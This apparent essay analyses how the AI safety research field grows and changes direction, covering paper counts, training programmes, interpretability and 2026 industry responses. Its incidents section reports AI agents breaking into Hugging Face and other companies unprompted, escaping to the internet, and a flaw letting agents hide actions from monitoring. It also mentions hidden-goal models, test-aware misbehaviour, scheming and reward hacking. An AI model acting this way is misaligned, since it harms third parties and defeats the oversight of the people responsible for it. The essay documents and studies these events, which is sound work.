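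The boundary between safety and neighbouring topics, such as truthfulness or fairness, is vague. A classifier that sees only titles and abstracts also depends on how authors describe their work. If a researcher who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2019 now calls the same kind of work "AI safety", the count rises even though nobody has changed topic. The count also doesn't measure how relevant each paper is to catastrophic risk. At the same time, it undercounts the field's output, much of which consists of blog posts, company reports and papers that never reached a conference.

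From 2022 to 2025, the headcount doubled while the number of safety papers rose more than 15-fold. In the six fields studied in 2008, a doubling of new authors multiplied the number of new papers by only 1.7 to 2.6. The comparison is loose because the headcount is a total, not a count of new authors, but the large gap suggests that most of the new safety papers came from people the headcount leaves out.

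The papers themselves support this. The paper count also included a search of the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one, or about 16%. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, but about 85% of the total increase came from papers with no such link. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting percentage. The search also misses perhaps a tenth of the links, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

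Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped for this, since they wanted the wider machine learning community to take up safety problems. But we can't tell from the figures why the outsiders came. Some may have taken a problem from a safety organisation's paper without any formal link to the organisation. Others may have followed the general interest in language models, and some may only have changed the words they use to describe their work.

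### Training programmes

Training programmes apply the contact model most directly, because they place newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. One of these programmes, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), led 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation in the paper count. It pairs fellows with mentors at non-profits and at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and meals. In 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

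MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. For summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 878 completed applications three cohorts earlier. So the number of places and mentors now limits MATS's growth more than any shortage of applicants does.

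MATS reported in 2026 that a tenth of its 527 alumni had co-founded an active AI safety start-up, and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. Its current figure is 75% of those who finished before 2026. But alumni would often have found a job in the field anyway, because they were interested enough to apply and MATS chose them from about 17 candidates per place. In a 2025 survey, alumni could say how MATS had helped them. MATS concludes from the answers that connections and credentials mattered most, although the most common answer was better research or technical skill (32 people), just ahead of a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

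MATS could test more fairly how much its fellowship adds. In summer 2026, mentors put 63 applicants on a waiting list, and the best of them were presumably almost as good as the last applicants to receive offers. MATS could compare these two groups after a few years, as researchers have done with narrow winners and losers of grants.

Insiders disagree about how the growth has affected quality. One critic argues that the typical fellow has become a worse contributor to the field, and that half of fellows could not explain at the end of the fellowship why AI might be an existential risk. MATS's side disputes this, saying that mentors' ratings and technical test scores have risen. Both could be right, since the technical scores do not measure what the critic cares about. The critic's concern is close to Soares's worry that recruitment dilutes a field.

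MATS's selection process may also steer newcomers towards existing agendas. On its empirical track in summer 2026, MATS used a composite score to decide which candidates could apply to particular mentors. Research skill made up half of the score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1 if a candidate's experience directly matched the mentors' projects and by 0.6 if it was distant from them. Candidates from unfamiliar areas therefore needed much higher scores before weighting to reach a mentor. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it favours topics that already have mentors.

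### How attention concentrates in large fields

Adding people to a field does not necessarily produce more new ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They found that when a subject publishes more papers a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. The list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year in large subjects.

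Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones, so new ideas get too little attention to gain a following. This would be a form of preferential attachment that strengthens as a field grows. Their evidence is correlational, and fields change in other ways as they grow, but the pattern holds across many fields.

AI safety is still small by this measure, with about a thousand papers a year at the three conferences. But its papers compete for attention within machine learning, where the same conferences accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025. A newcomer with an unfamiliar approach to safety may therefore already face the problem that Chu and Evans describe.

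Leading scientists can also keep others out of a field without meaning to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while everyone else published about 8% more. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

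Since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of a field, this is better causal evidence than most studies of science offer. Few of the scientists controlled journals or grants when they died, so they probably were not actively blocking rivals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge an established leader. The 8% effect is modest, though, and comes from mature fields in the life sciences. AI safety has younger leaders and changes topics faster, so its leaders may deter outsiders less.

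### The case of mechanistic interpretability

The most prominent example of concentration in AI safety is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network produces its answers by studying its internal parts. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI popularised it in 2020 with work on networks that recognise images. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, which made interpretability central to its safety research. In 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity down into simpler features, to find millions of features in one of its Claude models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

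Interpretability, including non-mechanistic approaches, overtook robustness to attacks in 2023 as the largest topic in the paper count. It accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, or 28%. Methods for training aligned models come next, at 20%.

Hendrycks doubts that the topic earned this position on merit. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes him calling the surge of interest "misguided" and attributing it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He isn't a neutral judge, because he has promoted a rival approach that studies how a network represents a whole concept without tracing each part. But his claim is plausible. A company that employs many of the best-known researchers, publishes striking results and offers jobs can make a topic attractive, and grants make it easier for students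 to enter. In 2024, the natural language processing researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe jokingly listed students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients among the reasons their own colleagues were joining in.

The surge could have other causes. Students can do interpretability experiments on small public models with little computing power, and the results are often interesting in themselves. Some people also came to the field because they feared that a capable model might behave well only during testing, so its outward behaviour would reveal little. As with tetracycline, it is hard to separate colleagues' influence from marketing and the product's appeal. The strong form of the charge would need evidence that researchers with no link to Anthropic or its funders were much slower to take up the topic.

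Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in two steps. In March 2025, it reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it gave the technique lower priority. Late that year, the team, which Neel Nanda leads, said it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, it would start from problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks and use the simplest method that worked. Transformer describes this as "effectively pulling back" from some of its mechanistic work. The team continued to work on interpretability, but much of what changed was its standard of evidence, since an elegant description of a network no longer counted for much unless it helped with a task.

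Supporters of the original ambition have a serious case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful, and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He has an obvious interest in his company's agenda, but Leo Gao, a researcher at rival OpenAI, also defended the ambitious version after Google DeepMind's announcement. Gao argued that only a real understanding of the mechanism will hold up when models change, whereas a method tuned to one task may fail without warning. He and his colleagues had also trained small models whose parts have few connections, and found them much easier to analyze.

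There is also some evidence that interpretability is useful in practice. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, interpretability explains only part of their success. Later that year, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these signs, the model misbehaved more often in tests, an effect that would have been hard to discover from its answers alone.

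The case supports neither side fully. Fashion and money probably attracted more people than the results justified at the time, but the results had some value, and a leading team responded to disappointing evidence within months. That response was much faster than the change Azoulay and colleagues saw after a leading scientist's death. The case also shows how much influence a few teams have, because many students will take Google DeepMind's change of direction as advice about what to study next.

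### Insularity and speed

More broadly, critics say AI safety researchers rely too much on one another. The publication Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people share funders, offices and friends, and some live together or date. Much of the research appears first on the forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic conferences and reinvent existing methods. Transformer is itself part of the world it criticises, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the field's largest funders.

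Insularity makes research faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he compares to three years in other fields. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, found it much easier to take people he already knew than to vet strangers. If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, as many of these researchers believe, a result could be useless by the time it passes peer review. Peer review in machine learning is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews.

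The main drawback is that shared mistakes can survive. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with the studies of the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. They argue that in both cases a small group of researchers expected a striking result and read too much into anecdotes. They want stronger evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously. Commercial interests also distort what gets published. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had a much lower bar for publishing claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its risks.

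Researchers can get most of the gain in speed without being insular, though. They can post a result publicly on the day they finish it and still ask a sceptical outsider to check it afterwards. Staying among friends mainly saves them the effort of explaining themselves to people who do not share their assumptions, and those people are the most likely to notice when an assumption is wrong. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at conferences. Only one of their answers, that they were too busy, had much to do with speed. The other answers were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to and that they did not know how to write conference papers.

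Staying apart also limits recruitment. In the contact model, a community whose members meet only each other soon runs out of people to recruit, however enthusiastic it is. Some topics that insiders consider important have barely reached the conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 9 are about AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and 5 are about models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. The outsiders who now write most of the conferences' safety papers have had little chance to come across either topic there.

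## What sets off sudden shifts and what survives them

A field can also change direction much faster than newcomers join it. A new method may make the old ones obsolete, enough people may have moved that the rest feel safe following, or an event outside the field may draw attention to a neglected problem. These causes often act together, but telling them apart can still help someone who hopes to shift a field. They can prepare for a crisis or make it easier for others to follow, but hardly anyone can arrange for a better method to arrive.

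### When a better method arrives

In 2011, computer vision researchers usually built object recognition programs in two stages. Hand-written procedures summarised each image, for example by recording the directions of edges in small patches, and a separate statistical classifier learned to sort the summaries into categories. Some researchers spent years improving the summaries. AlexNet, a deep network, learned both stages together, directly from the pixels. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at what a photograph showed. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Within two years, nearly all the leading entries used deep networks, and hand-written summaries had largely disappeared from new work on recognition.

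Language processing went through a similar change in 2018, when Google released BERT, a network that had learned from a large body of text by guessing missing words. Before that, a team building a program to answer questions and a team building one to judge film reviews would each design their own network, often starting from little more than a fixed list of numbers for each word. With BERT, both teams could take the same network, add a small layer and train it briefly on their own examples. BERT set records on eleven tasks, and much of the specialised design work was no longer worth doing.

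ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, removed the need for even brief training on many tasks, since users could describe what they wanted. Researchers who were building separate systems for summarising or translation now had to explain why anyone should prefer them. Many turned to testing large models that they could not afford to train themselves. But the displacement was less complete than in vision, and small models descended from BERT remained useful for search and for sorting text cheaply.

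ChatGPT's method was also not very new. OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 in 2020 that a large language model could do many tasks from a written description and a few examples. The later model was better, but much of the change in late 2022 was that supervisors, relatives and funders were all using the product, which made it much harder for a doctoral student to ignore than GPT-3 had been. A better method therefore explains most of the shift in vision but only part of the shift that followed ChatGPT.

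### Where Kuhn's account fits

Such changes are usually called "paradigm shifts", a term from the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, scientists normally share an admired example of good work and solve puzzles modelled on it. Results that do not fit pile up until people lose confidence, and then a new example wins followers. Kuhn's main addition is that the new example also changes what counts as a good question and a good answer, so the two sides may have no common test for settling their dispute.

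Vision researchers on both sides accepted the ImageNet score, which is probably why their argument was so short. AI safety fits Kuhn's account badly for a different reason. It has never had a single paradigm to overthrow. Kuhn described young sciences as collections of rival schools, each starting from its own foundations, and the dispute between Soares and Hendrycks over what counts as progress looks more like that than like a revolution. Safety researchers turned to language models mostly because a neighbouring field had built something new, not because anomalies had accumulated in their own theories.

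### What outlasts a change of method

Hendrycks and Woodside call these changes "tsunamis" and ask what someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could usefully have done. They find it very hard to imagine a technique from that time that would still apply. But a dataset might still be in use, and people who took up safety in 2009 might have become professors with their own students by 2022. They conclude that datasets, research communities and safety culture survive a tsunami, while algorithms, architectures and training techniques often do not. They consider a project doubly risky if it depends on the current method and does nothing to build the wider community, because it may leave nothing behind.

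ImageNet supports the claim about datasets. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published it in 2009, when most of the field used methods other than neural networks. Three years later it supplied the 1.2 million labelled photographs that AlexNet trained on and the contest that convinced the rest of the field. Language datasets became too easy sooner. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, appeared in 2018, and models passed its human baseline little more than a year later. SuperGLUE, its harder successor, appeared in 2019, and models passed its human baseline by early 2021. The questions in both were still meaningful, but they were too easy for the new models. A dataset is likely to outlast a change of method only if it is hard enough to measure progress in systems far better than any its makers have seen.

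Techniques survive sudden shifts better than Hendrycks and Woodside suggest. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s and were out of favour with most vision researchers for years before they returned as the basic design behind AlexNet. In safety research, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems in 2017 to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. Five years later the same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped to turn a language model into ChatGPT. It carried over because it needs only a system that produces behaviour and a person who can compare two samples.

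Descriptions of problems can last as well. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside thought reinforcement learning might be due for a sudden shift that would make the safety methods built for it obsolete. Companies have since applied reinforcement learning to language models on a large scale, and some of the old worries have returned. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had listed "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, among the concrete problems of AI safety. Ten years later, the evaluation group Transluce set out to examine reward hacking, among other behaviours, at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

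Most vision researchers learned the new method and stayed in the field. Their knowledge of how to summarise edges lost its value, but they could still design experiments. Neither case tests the claim about safety culture, because neither field had much safety culture to lose.

### Thresholds and sudden adoption

A field can also shift suddenly without a new method. In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose 100 people have thresholds for rioting of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

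If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still riot, but nobody would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting first. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is short. Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If *r* people are acting in one round, *F*(*r*) people act in the next, so the action stops at the first *r* for which

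*F*(*r*) = *r*

In the first crowd, *F*(*r*) is *r* + 1 until everyone has joined. In the second, *F*(1) = 1, so no one joins after the first person.

The result does not depend on the artificial assumption that the thresholds have no gaps. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Raising their standard deviation from 12 to 13 increases the number of people who join in from about four to practically all 100, even though the average stays the same and no single person is decisive.

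Granovetter warns that we can't infer people's opinions from the outcome. An observer would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. A field may similarly contain many researchers who think safety is worth working on but won't start until more of their colleagues, reviewers and potential employers take it seriously. In the contact model, each additional active researcher speeds up growth a little. In the threshold model, the tenth may bring in everyone else even if the first nine had no visible effect.

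Safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Thresholds can produce such a jump, but ChatGPT also gave everyone the same new system to study at the same time. Annual totals can't separate the two explanations. That would require having asked researchers beforehand what it would take for them to switch.

Some people try to lower thresholds on purpose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei describing one method. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that recruits may give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what candidates value.

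### Crises and the ideas at hand

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternatives available until politicians needed them. Hendrycks and Woodside apply this to AI, arguing that if a crisis alerts the world to the dangers, nobody will have time to develop safety measures from nothing, so researchers should have simple, well-tested ones ready. They point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when vaccine makers could draw on earlier work on mRNA. They also expect crises to be dangerous in themselves, because people under pressure accept more risk and, in a conflict, become more willing to build weapons with AI.

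AI companies had a similar plan. In June 2026, a month before the crisis, Amodei wrote in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far sought measures that would "tee up a fast reaction in the future", such as laws that make developers disclose their safety tests. He thought it was time to go further by requiring qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger and allowing the government to block any model that posed unacceptable risks.

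Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change is too strong for research fields, since no crisis preceded AlexNet. His claim that the response to a crisis depends on the ideas already available is easy to confirm by accident, because almost any measure adopted in a hurry will resemble some earlier proposal, especially in a field with as many published proposals as AI safety. A fair test must include the ideas that were equally ready but that nobody adopted.

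### The incidents of 2026 and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own by using software tools, and nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents had also attacked real companies during tests, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

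OpenAI reacted to the September incident by pausing the training of its most capable models. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, had already proposed that developers stop when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. It describes four versions: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, share one auditor and all pause if any model fails the auditor's tests, or be required by law to test and pause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the company policies it compared had all set conditions for halting development.

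OpenAI chose the weakest kind of pause. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and judged for itself when the repairs were good enough.

Some of the changes made around the pause have outlasted it. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training frontier models without live internet access, monitoring all internal use of models with tools, and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI was also still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can confirm little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses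 in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Safety cases

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for another measure, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In ordinary testing, a tester looks for faults and may stop after finding none, but whoever makes a safety case has the burden of arguing from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

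The idea of safety cases, including their application to training, existed before OpenAI adopted it. Nuclear power and aviation had long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development. Anthropic already had a version of the idea in its policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the company's commitment to make an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

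How fully it has done so is unclear. In September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. An outsider cannot tell from these statements how strong an argument has to be, or whether a weak one has ever stopped a training run.

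### Evaluators inside the companies

The response that drew the most attention was to bring outside evaluators into the companies. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. As a first step that did not depend on anyone else, Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

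In Granovetter's terms, Amodei had a threshold of zero and Altman a threshold of one. But promising access is much easier than granting it, so a company may have a far lower threshold for promising than for granting.

At the end of the month, the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with pledges that included working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes the accord as voluntary and quotes President Trump's praise for the executives' "tremendous self-policing". In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block models. The accord includes the part of his proposal that companies could accept without a law.

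Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Punto Informatico reports that six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic employees may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to black out information in categories defined in advance, but it cannot forbid publication.

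OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

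Critics have compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

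Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If so, the accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. The critics seem right that the programme falls short. At Anthropic, evaluators are allowed to see nearly everything except a few listed categories, while at OpenAI they see what each agreed assessment needs. OpenAI's arrangement can still produce useful findings, but it is worse at finding problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

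Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, believe that OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The public record does not settle which account is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, this bears on the claim that safety culture is durable, because a culture that survives a change of method may still be vulnerable to people's fear of the consequences of raising a concern.

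### What the incidents caused and what was already coming

The incidents are the clearest cause of OpenAI's new limits on internet access and its wider monitoring. These measures address the failures that occurred, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. Without an incident, the company might have relied on them alone for much longer.

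Outside evaluation has a more mixed history. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training meant to prevent scheming. Governments were also adding pressure, and on 28 May OpenAI (2026) had published a governance framework to show how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union.

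Amodei also gave two reasons for calling for a slower pace in September, which the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises as the growing use of AI to build its own successors and the Hugging Face attack. Only the second was a crisis in Friedman's sense. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and public warning had just brought safety concerns into the mainstream. These causes acted within a few weeks of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Most plausibly, evaluators would have gained more access anyway, and the incidents brought this forward and helped move them from reviewing a company's reports to working inside the company.

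Friedman was right that people reached for ideas they already had, but many other ideas were equally ready. The 2023 paper had set out a collective pause, a shared auditor and a legal duty to stop, and Amodei had published his proposal for a power to block models before the July incident. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing principles for legislation. Companies adopted the measures that each could start and end by itself. An idea therefore has to be available when a crisis comes and also suit whoever can act quickly, which in 2026 was mostly the companies.

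OpenAI has acknowledged this difficulty. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI therefore proposes that companies agree on capability limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. This is another threshold problem, since each company might accept limits if enough others did. The proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or how a company would satisfy it.

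The response was also fast partly because trained evaluators were already available, as Hendrycks and Woodside would have predicted. METR began work inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's essay, and could hardly have started so soon if it had first had to hire and train evaluators. Its staff already knew the company's risk reports. But few people can do this work, and METR now has assessments at both companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators also lack a viable business model, because nobody has settled who should pay for their work.

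The arrangements at OpenAI are short, too. Transluce has agreed to six weeks, and Apollo is sending six people for four months. If both started when they announced their pilots in November, Transluce will finish around the end of December and Apollo in March 2027, and OpenAI will then have to decide whether to invite them back.

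## How far breakthroughs and shifts can be predicted

In a 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside doubted that anyone could judge a new deep learning method just by thinking about it. Researchers still argue about why some standard methods work, years after adopting them, so predicting the effect of an untested method should be even harder. Most reasonable ideas fail, and the pair thought running an experiment was nearly always quicker than reasoning about the result. In the same post, they also suggested that a whole branch of machine learning was due for an upheaval. These views are compatible because someone can expect a shift without knowing when it will come or which idea will cause it.

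### Expert judgement of single papers

Conference reviewers judge thousands of papers a year before anyone knows how influential they will be. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how much two groups of reviewers would agree. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed both reviews.

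| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, and each accepted about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees that chose at random would have shared about 24% of their choices, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. With so few accepted papers in the sample, the true overlap could be from 38% to a little over 60%. (Hendrycks and Woodside say each committee rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted, but these counts give 49% or 50%.) NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a second committee would again have changed about half of the accepted papers.

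Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers after seven years, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. But for the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was still only 0.22, so scores explained about 5% of the variation. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

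The score was meant to measure quality, and reviewers marked separately whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, that mark predicted impact slightly better than the score did, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use. They conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at picking out influential ones, though the second skill is more useful for finding the few papers that shift a field.

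### Language models as judges of ideas

Unlike a reviewer, who can see a paper's results, a planner has to choose between ideas that nobody has tried. Several teams have tested whether language models can help. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from the same conference paper, removed the results from their descriptions, and asked a model which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after its training data ended. It chose correctly for 77% of them, compared with about 52% without the extra training.

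They also asked 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five people on each. The majority opinion was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the system on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. The system also had the harder test, because its answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two ideas swapped places. But 45 pairs are too few to measure its accuracy precisely, and the usual margin of error puts it between about 50% and 78%.

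A more serious problem is that researchers mostly publish new methods that beat the old ones. A system could do well by recognising which idea is the paper's own, without knowing why it works. Wen and colleagues partly checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested 33 unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. Accuracy fell to 63.6% (21 out of 33) on these ideas, where no journal or conference had filtered out the failures. That result is encouraging, but random guessing could also score this well by chance.

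Much smaller models can learn the same task, at least for ideas similar to their training data. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model small enough for a single graphics processor on results from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on language tasks, against 61.1% for GPT-5. On recent work in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no version got more than half of the pairs right. Guessing afresh each time would score 25% under the swapping rule, so the model had learned something that applies to other fields. But the main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so 77.1% is a poor guide to how well the model would predict future research.

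Models can be tested on how much better one idea is than another, as well as on which is better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict the score that each of 269 proposed changes to a machine learning program would produce. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the size of their effects (*R*² = 0.49). Under a simple bell-curve model, choosing the idea it ranks highest yields on average √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea, which is valuable when experiments are expensive.

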